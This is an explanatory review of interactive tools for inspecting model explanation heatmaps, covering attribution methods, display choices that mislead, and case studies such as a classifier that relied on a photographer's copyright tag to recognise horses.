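# Interactive tools for inspecting model explanations: what experts can verify with them and how they mislead

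## Explanation heatmaps and the terms used to judge them

An explanation heatmap is a coloured layer over a machine-learning model's input that marks the parts that drove the model's output. Many programs for inspecting models display heatmaps and let users explore them alongside the original image, signal or text. Doctors, engineers and scientists use these programs to check whether a model bases its decisions on sensible grounds. Most research on expert users comes from medicine, typically from radiology.

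A radiologist opens a chest X-ray, and the software reports "pneumonia, 82%". It overlays a large red patch on the base of the right lung and a smaller orange one on the hospital's tag in the corner. Before acting on the diagnosis, the radiologist must decide whether the model used the right part of the image. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2026) advises radiologists to check whether the explanation makes clinical sense, whether it marks irrelevant things such as labels and artefacts, and whether the model's confidence fits the difficulty of the case. To check the explanation, the radiologist needs to know what the colours mean, which depends on how the software computed them.

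An attribution is a score for how much one part of the input, such as a pixel, a time point in a recording, a word or a table column, contributed to the model's output. A heatmap, or saliency map, shows attributions as colours over the raw input, which is the image, signal, text or record as the expert would see it without the model. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* explains that a heatmap for a model that detects left bundle branch block, a delay in the heart's electrical wiring, should mark the tall spike in each heartbeat, because the delay changes the spike's shape.

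### Four ways to compute an attribution

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the plain gradient. Let $S_c(I)$ be the score that a network gives to class $c$ (say, pneumonia) for an image $I$. The attribution of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ is

$$M_{ij} = \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ij}} \right|$$

The derivative measures how fast the score changes as the pixel brightens slightly. A single backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses, gives this derivative for every pixel. Taking the absolute value removes the sign, so the map does not distinguish pixels that support the diagnosis from pixels that count against it.

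The plain gradient measures only how the output responds to very small changes around the image, so it is unreliable wherever the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the one-variable example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the attribution is zero, even though increasing $x$ from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

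Their own method, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a path. The user picks a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as an all-black image. For an input $x$ and a model $F$, the attribution of feature $i$ is

$$(x_i - x'_i) \times \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

In practice, the software starts from the black image and brightens it in small steps until it becomes the X-ray. It records each pixel's slope at every step, averages the slopes and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change. In the levelled-off example with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope is ½ and the change is 2, so the attribution is 1, as it should be. The attributions always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. Sundararajan and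 colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough and recommend using the sum as a check.

Integrated Gradients depends on the choice of baseline. Because of the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$, a pixel that is black in the X-ray gets a score of zero against a black baseline, however much the model relies on it. Air appears dark on an X-ray, so if a model recognises a collapsed lung by a dark area, the heatmap may be faint there.

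Grad-CAM works on larger regions. It applies to convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, took the feature maps $A^k$ of the last such layer, where they expected the best compromise between meaningful content and spatial detail. With $y^c$ as the score for class $c$ and $Z$ as the number of cells in a map, they computed

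$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big( \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k \Big)$$

The weight $\alpha_k^c$ is the average slope of the class score over feature map $k$. The heatmap $L^c$ is the weighted sum of all the feature maps, with ReLU replacing every negative value with zero so that regions that lowered the score don't appear. Grad-CAM therefore highlights broad regions that favour the chosen class. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for each class marks the matching animal.

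The result is also coarse. In two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the map had 14 by 14 cells, which the software stretched over the whole image. On a chest X-ray 35 cm wide, each cell would be 2.5 cm wide. The smooth outline of the coloured patch comes from the stretching and carries no information about the model. Most heatmaps that clinicians see are of this kind.

SHAP, by Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, takes its scores from game theory. The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the $n$ features in a set $N$, and the payoff is the model's output:

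$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!} \Big[ f_{S \cup \{i\}}(x) - f_S(x) \Big]$$

The term $f_S(x)$ is the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. The formula is equivalent to revealing the features one at a time, measuring how much the expected output changes when feature $i$ is revealed, and averaging that change over every possible order. The number of subsets doubles with each added feature, so software approximates the sum by sampling. On images, it often also scores patches instead of single pixels.

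SHAP scores depend on the background data used to fill in features not yet revealed. Many versions fill these in as if features were independent, which gives the model combinations that never occur in reality. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that these unnatural inputs could distort the scores.

Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value can disagree even when they use the same baseline. For example, a model might output the smaller of two features, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with both features at 0 in the baseline and an input of $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$. Integrated Gradients credits the whole output to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the path from baseline to input. The Shapley value gives each feature ½, because the output rises only once both are present. Sundararajan and colleagues, who favour Integrated Gradients, concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

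### How the baseline changes the heatmap

A small example shows how much the baseline matters. Suppose a model scores X-rays by $f = 2a + 5b$, where $a$ is the brightness of a lesion and $b$ is the strength of a hospital tag in the corner. For one patient, $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.2$, so the score is 2.2.

The tag is a spurious feature, also called a shortcut, because it predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. A model can learn such a feature when, for example, one hospital treats sicker patients than the others and prints its own tag on their images. The model can use the tag to predict disease just as it would use a lesion. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) point out in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* that calling a feature spurious ultimately takes domain expertise.

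For a model this simple, Integrated Gradients and SHAP agree. Each feature's contribution is its weight times its distance from the baseline.

| Calculation | Lesion | Tag |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions, baseline with neither lesion nor tag ($a = 0$, $b = 0$) | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Contributions, baseline that already contains the tag ($a = 0$, $b = 0.2$) | 1.2 | 0 |
| Plain gradient (no baseline) | 2 | 5 |

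The same model and X-ray yield different heatmaps depending on the baseline, even though both are calculated correctly. With a baseline of zero, the tag is almost as bright as the lesion, but the corner is dark if the baseline contains the tag. The plain gradient produces a third heatmap, in which the tag is by far the brightest spot, because it measures how steeply the score responds to each feature without accounting for how much of the feature is present.

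The second baseline is plausible. Lundberg and Lee show that, for a linear model with independent features, SHAP calculates each feature's contribution by multiplying its weight by the difference between its value and its average in the background data. Suppose a hospital prints the same tag on all its X-rays and uses those X-rays as the background. The average tag value is then 0.2, and the tag's contribution is zero for every patient. If the hospital mixes in outside images until only half the background carries the tag, the contribution rises to 0.5, even though the model relies on the tag just as much as before. A dark corner of the heatmap can therefore mean either that the model ignores the tag or that the background images had it too.

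Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that the model scores near zero and that carries no signal. For photographs, both a black image and an image of pure noise meet that description. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) stress in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* that every baseline involves an assumption about what it means for a feature to be missing. If a viewer does not state the baseline, a radiologist using it cannot tell which comparison the colours represent.

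### What a heatmap leaves out

Even with a well-chosen baseline, a heatmap shows only where the important information lies, not which property of that place mattered. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, give the example of a network that estimates people's ages from their faces. For three people in different age groups, the heatmaps all marked the area around the eyes. After examining the network's internal features, the researchers concluded that it had responded to large irises in the small child, to visible eyebrows and more of the white of the eye in the young adult, and to heavy wrinkles in the person over 60.

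Their example of a woodpecker, the Northern Flicker, is more troubling. The heatmap highlighted the bird's head, with its black eye and red stripe, but did not show whether the model had relied on colour or shape. The closer analysis found that the most relevant feature was the dotted texture of the plumage. In the radiologist's case, a red patch over the base of the lung is equally consistent with a model that responds to the cloudy texture of pneumonia and one that responds to a tube crossing the same spot.

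A heatmap also omits how features combine. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) note in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that heatmaps rest on the assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently. For example, one toy model might multiply its two features, $x_1 x_2$, and another might average them, $(x_1 + x_2)/2$. If both features are 1 and the baseline is 0, each model outputs 1, and both Integrated Gradients and SHAP give every feature a score of ½. But removing $x_2$ lowers the averaging model's output to ½ and the multiplying model's to 0. If $x_1$ is a lesion and $x_2$ a hospital tag, the multiplying model detects disease only in patients whose X-ray carries the tag, yet its heatmap is identical to the averaging model's. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that Integrated Gradients addresses neither interactions between features nor the logic of the network.

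### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model uses, and plausible if it looks right to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers often confuse the two properties, and that this is dangerous when an explanation could influence a serious decision. For example, when a judge reads a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be worse than no explanation.

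A heatmap can have either property without the other. If a model relies on the hospital tag, a heatmap that marks the tag is faithful but implausible, while one that marks the lung is plausible but unfaithful. Durak and colleagues consider the second case more worrying because nobody can distinguish such a heatmap from a faithful one by looking at it. An orange patch over the tag is also ambiguous, because the model may have learned a shortcut or the attribution method may have produced an artefact.

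Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether a heatmap is faithful by looking at it, because a person who already knew how the model worked would need no explanation. Showing that a heatmap helps users make better decisions doesn't show that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when the highlighting looked sensible, and their decisions would improve, but the highlighting would reveal nothing about how the model reached its output.

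One common check on faithfulness, called erasure, is to delete the parts of the input with the highest attributions and see whether the output changes. But Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the output may change only because an X-ray with a hole in it resembles nothing in the training data. Researchers can also train a model with a deliberate fault and test whether heatmaps expose it, which heatmaps sometimes fail to do. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be faithful on every input, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task and kind of input.

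### One decision and the whole model

A heatmap is a local explanation, which means it concerns one decision. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over many inputs. A radiologist wants to know whether to accept a particular diagnosis, while the engineer or physician who vets the software for the hospital wants to know whether the model is fit for use. A heatmap that marks the lung in one X-ray helps very little with vetting, because the fault may appear only in other images. For example, if the model relies on a tag that appears in some X-rays, a heatmap of an X-ray without the tag can't reveal this.

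Many tools turn local attributions into a global ranking of features by averaging the absolute values of each feature's attributions over all the training data. *Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2022) calls these rankings makeshift, because local methods were never meant to give a global view.

Averaging can mislead, as the tag model above shows. Suppose only one X-ray in a hundred carries the tag. With a baseline of zero, the tag contributes 1.0 to the score of that X-ray and nothing to the other 99, so its average contribution is 0.01. If lesion brightness averages 0.3 across all patients, its average contribution is 0.6. The tag therefore ranks far below the lesion, although it supplied nearly half of the score for the tagged patient in the example.

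### Overtrust and two biases

Overtrust means relying on a model or tool more than its reliability warrants. It shows when people follow wrong output. For example, a radiologist overtrusts a model if they accept its mistakes as readily as its correct answers, but usually agreeing with a very accurate model is not overtrust.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and neglect evidence against it. In the opening scene, a radiologist with this bias would see a clear lung but still report pneumonia because the software did. Durak and colleagues warn that a visually persuasive heatmap may strengthen this tendency.

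Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, notice or trust evidence that fits what one already believes. A radiologist who already suspected pneumonia may take the red patch over the lung as proof and overlook the orange patch on the tag. If one attribution method marks a mass in the lung and another marks the edge of the image, the same bias can lead the radiologist to believe whichever heatmap matches their own impression. Durak and colleagues advise radiologists to consult the validation data, report the discrepancy to the vendor or the hospital's informatics team, and judge the case without deferring to either heatmap.

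## How the tools connect a heatmap to the raw input

An attribution method produces a grid of numbers, often one for each pixel in each colour channel. Before a radiologist sees a heatmap on an X-ray, the viewer's developer has to choose which model output to explain, how to combine and smooth the numbers, where to cut off extreme values, which colours to use and how to fit the heatmap to the X-ray. Two viewers can therefore show different heatmaps for the same model, image and attribution method.

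### From the model's output to the colours on the screen

A classifier gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. A heatmap can explain either the logit or the probability. The probability of one class depends on the logits of all the others, so explaining it also covers why the model chose that class over the others, as Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*. Suppose a shadow on an X-ray lowers the logit for heart failure and leaves the logit for pneumonia unchanged. The probability of pneumonia rises, so a heatmap of that probability marks the shadow, while a heatmap of the pneumonia logit leaves it blank. The tool should therefore label each heatmap with the class and score it explains.

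The attribution method has its own settings, and these affect the heatmap. The open-source toolkit xaitk-saliency, described in *Xaitk-Saliency* (Hu, Tunison et al., 2023), makes many altered copies of the image, for example by sliding a blank square across it, and runs the model on each copy. It then gives a high score to the regions whose removal lowers the model's score for the class. The toolkit needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works with almost any model, but the heatmap depends on how the user covers the image. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (Tětková, Dreier et al., 2024) reports a similar problem with networks trained to spot diseased and damaged barley kernels. The heatmaps came from LIME, which removes patches of an image at random and fits a simple model to the changes in output. Dividing the same kernel into different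 patches changed the heatmap.

A colour image has three channels, and many methods give each pixel a score for every channel. The software has to merge these three scores into one number. Tětková and colleagues compare four ways of doing this, which give very different results for the two made-up pixels below.

| Scores for red, green, blue | Mean | Maximum | Largest absolute value | Root mean square |
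|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, −0.6, 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.49 |
| −0.6, −0.6, −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

Taking the mean makes the first pixel vanish from the heatmap. The last two methods discard the sign, so the second pixel looks like strong evidence for the diagnosis even though it counts entirely against it.

Heatmaps from coarse methods such as Grad-CAM also have to be enlarged to the size of the image. They can be 32 times smaller than the image in both width and height, according to *F-CAM* (2021), so a 224 by 224 pixel image gets a grid of 7 by 7 cells. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) adds that a cell's value can depend on a much larger part of the image than the square it colours. A highlighted patch over the base of the lung may therefore reflect something next to it.

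The next choice is the range of values that the colours cover. Attributions usually include a few very large values and many small ones. In a photograph of a fireboat, Sundararajan and colleagues found that a linear scale showed roughly the top 500 pixels, which held only 7.7% of the total attribution. The heatmap showed the water jets on the left but omitted the boat and the jets on the right. Across 63 images, it took around 150,000 of a million pixels to cover 80% of the attribution. To cover three quarters of the attribution in the fireboat picture, the display had to include pixels 25 times weaker than the strongest one. On a brightness scale of 0 to 255, these pixels had a value of about 10, which looks black. The usual remedy is clipping, which gives every value above a cutoff the same full brightness. Clipping the top 1% of pixels raised the weaker pixels to about 50, which is visible,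 but the viewer could no longer rank the strongest pixels.

Many programs scale each heatmap to its own maximum. If the highest attribution is 0.9 in one X-ray and 0.009 in another, both maxima appear in the same deep red, and a radiologist cannot see that one is a hundred times weaker. *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) reports that Grad-CAM's values can be so close to zero that this scaling becomes numerically unreliable. Tětková and colleagues instead use one scale for a whole set of images and set its top at the 99th percentile, so that a few outliers don't make everything else look faint. *Expresso-AI* (2026), a system for detecting signs of depression in videos of faces, scales its heatmaps over the whole clip, which keeps the frames comparable. But the published heatmaps show absolute values, so a viewer cannot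 tell whether a bright mouth counted as evidence for or against depression.

A tool that keeps the sign of each score needs two colours and a legend. The xaitk-saliency demonstration shows evidence for a class in blue and evidence against it in red. VBridge, a tool for health records, uses red for features that raise a patient's risk and blue for those that lower it. A doctor who switched from one tool to the other without reading the legend would read the explanations backwards. Sundararajan and colleagues note that negative scores often just add clutter, lining the other side of an edge that already has positive scores, but that in other places a whole feature counts against the class. They recommend showing experts both signs at first and hiding the negative scores only if they prove redundant.

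Finally, software can fill small holes in the heatmap and delete isolated specks. This makes the map easier to read, but it deletes evidence if the model relies on a fine texture or on tiny lesions. Sundararajan and colleagues tested some of these choices with five ophthalmologists, who checked photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes, with two of the five judging each image. On 87 images, they preferred the unclipped heatmap to a heavily clipped one by about two to one. The unclipped heatmap missed important features more often but marked irrelevant ones less often. On 51 images, they preferred clean outlines to the clipped heatmap, again by about two to one, although the outlines missed important features more often.

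The test measured which display the doctors liked, which may not be the best one for finding the model's faults. In one retinal image, the clipped heatmap marked a notch, which is not a sign of disease. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that the model learned the notch as a shortcut because some makes of camera had photographed more patients with certain grades of the disease. A developer who tuned the display to remove marks that seem irrelevant could remove the only visible sign of this shortcut.

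### Controls for exploring a heatmap

A heatmap laid over an image hides part of it. In the xaitk-saliency demonstration, the user can adjust how the heatmap lies over the photograph. Other solutions are an outline that leaves the inside of the region clear, or a button that switches the heatmap off. Switching it off matters most to someone who wants to form an independent opinion of the image. *GeoXplain* (2026), a tool for weather-forecasting models, can draw attributions as contour lines over a map of the physical quantity they explain, such as temperature. The two layers have separate colour scales but share a timeline, so a meteorologist can step through a forecast and watch both change.

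Side-by-side views help a user choose between models. iNNvestigate-GUI (Garcea, Famouri and colleagues, 2020) shows several networks' heatmaps for the same image, alongside each network's top predictions. Hu and colleagues used xaitk-saliency to compare two models that find people and vehicles in drone photographs. The models had fairly similar scores on the standard accuracy measure (30.8 and 25.9) and detected much the same objects with high confidence in the sample images. For pedestrians, one model's heatmaps highlighted the head and feet, while the other's highlighted the torso. It isn't obvious which is better. A model that relies on feet might fail when a parked car hides them, but the heatmaps alone cannot establish that. Hu and colleagues leave open whether heatmap quality predicts how well a model handles new data.

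A user can test such a guess by changing the input and running the model again. *A User Interface for Explaining Machine Learning Model Explanations* (Kadir, Selim and colleagues, 2023) presents EMILE-UI, a viewer with this test built in. The user uploads a model and an image and picks an attribution method. The program then removes pixels in two orders, one starting with the highest attributions and the other with the lowest, and plots how the model's output changes. If the heatmap is faithful, the first curve should fall early and the second should stay high until most of the image is gone. The user can choose a percentage to remove with a slider and see the two altered images. In the published example, the model's answer changed from "automobile" to "cat" after the program removed the area around the number plate.

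That result suggests the model relied on the plate, but as in any erasure check, the model may have reacted to the erasure itself instead. The method behind EMILE-UI reduces this problem by filling the erased areas with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels, which makes their shape less informative. Kadir and colleagues write that a user can be sure a heatmap is unfaithful if its curves are inconsistent, but one image is not enough to be sure. They had not yet tested the program with users.

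All these operations start from an image that somebody has already chosen. With thousands of images, a user who picks at random may never open the one that reveals a fault. iNNvestigate-GUI has a panel that suggests which images to inspect. It plots each image as a point, with the models' average confidence on the horizontal axis and the number of different answers they gave on the vertical axis. Images at the top right, on which confident models disagree, may be unusual or may fool some of the models. Garcea and colleagues advise also checking some images at the bottom right, where the models confidently agree, because all the models may have learned the same bias from the data.

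Nine computer engineering students tried the program on two tasks with everyday photographs, and seven said they could not easily have done them without it. They gave it an average usability score of 73, where 68 is typical. The tasks had no planted faults, so the score does not measure whether the students would have found one. The panel sorts images by the models' answers and ignores the heatmaps, so an image that a model gets right for the wrong reason does not stand out.

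### Shared Interest: sorting cases by their explanations

Some programs sort by the explanations themselves. ViRelAy, for instance, groups similar heatmaps. Shared Interest, by Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2022), in *Shared Interest*, compares each heatmap with a region that a person has marked. Let $G$ be the set of pixels that the person marked, such as the outline of a skin lesion, and $S$ the set of pixels that the attribution method highlights. Three measures describe how they overlap:

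$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|G \cup S|}, \qquad \text{GTC} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|G|}, \qquad \text{SC} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|S|}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is the overlap between the heatmap and the person's region, as a share of everything in either one. Ground truth coverage (GTC) is the share of the person's region that the heatmap covers. Saliency coverage (SC) is the share of the heatmap that falls inside the person's region.

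Suppose a dermatologist marks 100 pixels as lesion, the heatmap highlights 80, and 60 pixels are in both. The union contains 100 + 80 − 60 = 120 pixels, so IoU is 60/120 = 0.50. GTC is 60/100 = 0.60, so the heatmap misses 40% of the lesion. SC is 60/80 = 0.75, so a quarter of the highlighted pixels lie outside the lesion.

Most attribution methods give every pixel a score, so the user needs a threshold to decide which pixels belong to $S$. A stricter threshold might keep only the 40 strongest pixels of the same heatmap, 36 of them in the lesion. SC then rises to 0.90, GTC falls to 0.36 and IoU falls to about 0.35, although neither the model nor the attributions have changed. Methods that highlight connected areas also tend to score higher than those that highlight scattered pixels. Boggust and colleagues therefore compare scores only within one method and one threshold.

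The program combines the overlap with whether the prediction was right, which gives eight cases. The examples in the table come from a model that labels everyday photographs.

| Overlap | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High IoU | *Human aligned*: nearly all of a trailer truck is highlighted | *Confuser*: a moped is highlighted, but the model answers "motor scooter" |
| High SC, low GTC | *Sufficient subset*: only the tyre of a tractor | *Insufficient subset*: the faces of two dogs in a shopping cart, and the model names the breed |
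| High GTC, low SC | *Context dependent*: a streetcar and its tracks | *Context confusion*: a trailer truck and the field beside it, and the model answers "harvester" |
| Low IoU | *Sufficient context*: a helmet in a picture of a snowmobile | *Distractor*: a church behind a moped, and the model answers "church" |

Someone looking for shortcuts in a model's reasoning would start with *sufficient context*, where the model was right but the heatmap lies mostly outside the marked object. An accuracy score counts these images as successes. The cases can overlap. If a heatmap covers 10 pixels of a 100-pixel lesion and nothing outside it, SC is 1 but IoU is 0.10, so the image fits both *sufficient subset* and *sufficient context*. Users also have to decide which scores count as high or low for their own data.

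Boggust and colleagues tried the program with two experts. One, a dermatologist, spent 30 minutes examining a model that classified skin lesions as malignant or benign, with LIME heatmaps and lesion outlines from a public dataset. The *human aligned* images built some trust. Heatmaps that spread onto the surrounding skin interested the dermatologist, because cancer cells can extend beyond the visible pigment and the model might have detected something that doctors miss. But many of the *sufficient context* and *distractor* heatmaps marked skin at the edge of the picture or artefacts that occurred only in the benign images. The dermatologist had tolerated a few such cases, but after seeing how many there were, concluded, "I would discard the model."

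The second expert was a machine-learning researcher who had helped invent an attribution method and had earlier tried it on a set of beer reviews. In 45 minutes with those reviews, the researcher found that the single word "beautiful" was enough for the model to predict a high rating for appearance. The researcher already knew that general praise could sway the model but had not noticed that word so quickly before. The researcher also found wrong or incomplete markings in some reviews, which had never stood out when reading an unsorted file.

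These sessions show that sorting can bring a repeated fault to an expert's attention, but not how much it helps. The dermatologist never examined the model without the program, and the researcher already knew the reviews from having done the job without it.

In a third demonstration, the user marks any part of an image, and the program lists the classes whose heatmaps overlap that part most. On a photograph of a dog and a person, the program listed "sombrero", "cowboy hat" and "bonnet" when the user marked the person's hat, and "cleaver", "notebook" and "space bar" when the user marked the hand. The model had no class for hands, so it may have learned to associate hands with objects that people hold or touch.

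A high overlap shows that the heatmap agrees with a person, which is a form of plausibility, but not that it is faithful to the model. An attribution method that ignored the model and traced the most prominent object would score a high IoU on most photographs. If a model relied on a hospital tag, a faithful heatmap would score zero against a radiologist's outline of the lung. Boggust and colleagues acknowledge that Shared Interest inherits any inaccuracy in the heatmaps.

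The marked region can be doubtful too. Barley experts judge a kernel as a whole, and a kernel infected with the fungus pink fusarium may look pinkish all over. For a kernel that has lost part of its skin, Tětková and colleagues ask whether the expert should mark the bare area or its border. They had one person mark only the images where the answer was obvious. A person's outline records where the object or damage is, but a model might reasonably use a smaller or larger area.

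Judging the overlap by eye adds another source of error. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, asked 90 people, most of them probably without a background in AI, whether heatmaps captured the object in everyday photographs. One group saw a solid mask, another contour lines and the third a full heatmap. Each participant looked at nine versions of the same attributions, drawn with different thresholds or colour ranges, and chose all that fitted. For every rise of 0.1 in IoU, people accepted about 0.8 more versions with heatmaps or contours, but only about 0.4 more with masks. With a heatmap, they could dismiss the dim areas as unimportant. They also more readily accepted a map that spilled over the object than one that covered too little of it. A tool with a generous colour range may therefore make a model look more sensible than a tool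 with a strict one.

### Tables and health records

A table has no image to overlay with colours, so most tools list its columns with a bar for each attribution. This is a problem in hospitals, because the columns are often statistics that doctors don't use. For instance, a model might receive the slope of a child's pulse over an operation, where a doctor would look at the pulse itself. *VBridge* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool, designed with six clinicians at a children's hospital, that connects such statistics to the original measurements. Its models predict complications after heart surgery and were trained on the records of 1,826 children, a quarter of whom had complications.

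VBridge calculates SHAP values and groups related features, such as everything derived from the pulse. Each group's bar shows the sum of its features' contributions. This makes a list of hundreds of features manageable but can hide opposing effects. If the average pulse adds 0.3 to the score and the pulse's slope subtracts 0.3, the two cancel out in the group's bar. A doctor can open the group, draw a line from a feature to the recording it came from, and compare the recording with those of similar patients.

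Cheng and colleagues describe the normal range as the 95% confidence interval of the low-risk patients' average. This interval reflects how precisely the average is known, so it is very narrow for a large group. With 550 low-risk children, as in one of their examples, it would extend only 0.08 standard deviations on either side of the average. If the values followed a bell curve, more than nine in ten low-risk children would fall outside it. A range meant to cover most healthy children would have to be far wider.

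VBridge also highlights the periods of a recording that most affect a feature. To find them, it replaces a short stretch with a straight line, recalculates the feature and records how much it changes. The highlighting therefore shows which minutes made the slope of the pulse so steep, but a doctor could easily misread it as directly showing which minutes changed the prediction.

In the first of two VBridge case studies, a clinician examined a two-month-old whom the model had predicted to be at high risk. The operation and the time on the heart-lung machine had both been unusually long. VBridge lets the user reset one abnormal value to the edge of the normal range and run the model again. Neither reset changed the prediction, and the clinician concluded that other factors were important. Another possible reason is that long operations usually involve a long time on the machine, so resetting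 one value may leave the same information in the other.

The second clinician began with the raw records of an 11-month-old and expected no complications. The model predicted a high risk of lung complications, and its explanation highlighted two blood measurements that the clinician had overlooked or never used for this purpose. The clinician then came to agree with the model. Cheng and colleagues don't report whether the child had complications, so it's unclear whether the clinician was right to change their mind or trusted the model too much. They also warn that starting from the prediction and then looking for support in the records may encourage confirmation bias, but they did not test this.

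### Language models

When the input is text, a tool can colour the words themselves. In one beer review that Boggust and colleagues examined, the model correctly predicted the aroma rating, but the highlighted word, "zilch", referred to the taste. A reader can spot this at once because the highlighting is in the sentence. A tool can also print the exact attribution beside each word, which avoids several of the problems with images.

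Highlighted words explain one output. To study what a language model has learned more generally, researchers use sparse autoencoders, additional networks that break the model's internal activity into many learned features. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable thing, such as music albums. The website Neuronpedia gives each feature its own page, with a short description and the passages that activate the feature most strongly. The page colours each word in these passages by how active the feature was there. Unlike an attribution, this colour doesn't show how much the word contributed to the model's output.

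*Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers about 65,000 features in each of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. That makes roughly 1.7 million features, far too many to read about one page at a time. The paper's program, SAE Semantic Explorer, starts from a list of concepts, such as animals and foods. For each concept, it finds features whose descriptions are similar to the concept and plots them on a map, where similar features should lie close together. Clicking on a feature opens its description, with a link to its Neuronpedia page.

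Flattening thousands of dimensions into two can place similar features far apart on the map. Yan and colleagues found that the map misrepresented the distance between two features for music albums that were in fact nearest neighbours. To make such errors visible, they added a network diagram that links overlapping groups of similar features.

The search depends on descriptions that another language model wrote by summarising the words that most activate each feature. If a description is wrong, the search may miss the feature or return it under the wrong concept. In many layers, a search for "fox" returned features about Fox News, with "wolf" as the nearest neighbour. The user has to read the passages to find out what such a feature responds to. Even the passages can mislead, because many features respond to several unrelated things, and a page that lists only the strongest examples can make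 such a feature seem to have a single meaning.

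## Case reports: wrongly learned features that experts found

The best evidence that heatmaps can expose a bad model comes from case reports in which someone noticed a strange heatmap, suspected that the model relied on the wrong feature, and tested the idea. These reports prove that people can find faults this way, but they don't show how often experts miss them, because nobody writes up the cases where an expert looked at a faulty model's heatmaps and saw nothing wrong. Reports also differ in how well they confirm the fault. A bright patch in an odd place only suggests that the model relies on that feature. To confirm it, someone has to change the feature in the input, or retrain the model without it, and see the output change.

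### The horse classifier and the photographer's tag

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years as a benchmark for recognising 20 kinds of object. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on it. One was a deep neural network first trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that measures edge patterns in small image patches, summarises them statistically and passes the summary to a linear model. The table gives their average precision, an accuracy score with a maximum of 100.

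| Class | Fisher vector classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.5 | 81.6 |
| Boat | 70.9 | 77.2 |
| Bird | 45.9 | 80.8 |
| Average of all 20 classes | 60.0 | 72.1 |

The older classifier was worse overall but almost equally good at horses. To see why, the researchers made heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the model's output and passes it back through the model one layer at a time. If $R_j$ is the part of the output credited to neuron $j$, and $z_{ij}$ is what neuron $i$ in the layer below contributed to neuron $j$, then neuron $i$ receives

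$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j$$

For example, if a neuron has a credit of 10 and received contributions of 3 and 1 from two neurons below it, it passes 7.5 to the first and 2.5 to the second. At the end, every pixel has an attribution, and these add up to the model's output.

On one horse picture, the network's heatmap marked the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's was brightest over a small copyright tag in the lower left corner. The researchers then searched the dataset and found similar tags on about a fifth of the horse pictures, all from the same online archive of horse photographs. The tags had been visible for almost a decade. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that people who checked the pictures looked at the horses and ignored the text.

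The researchers confirmed the fault by editing pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the classifier detected a horse. The second edit is more convincing because erasing part of a picture can change the output just by damaging the picture, whereas damage is unlikely to make a car look like a horse.

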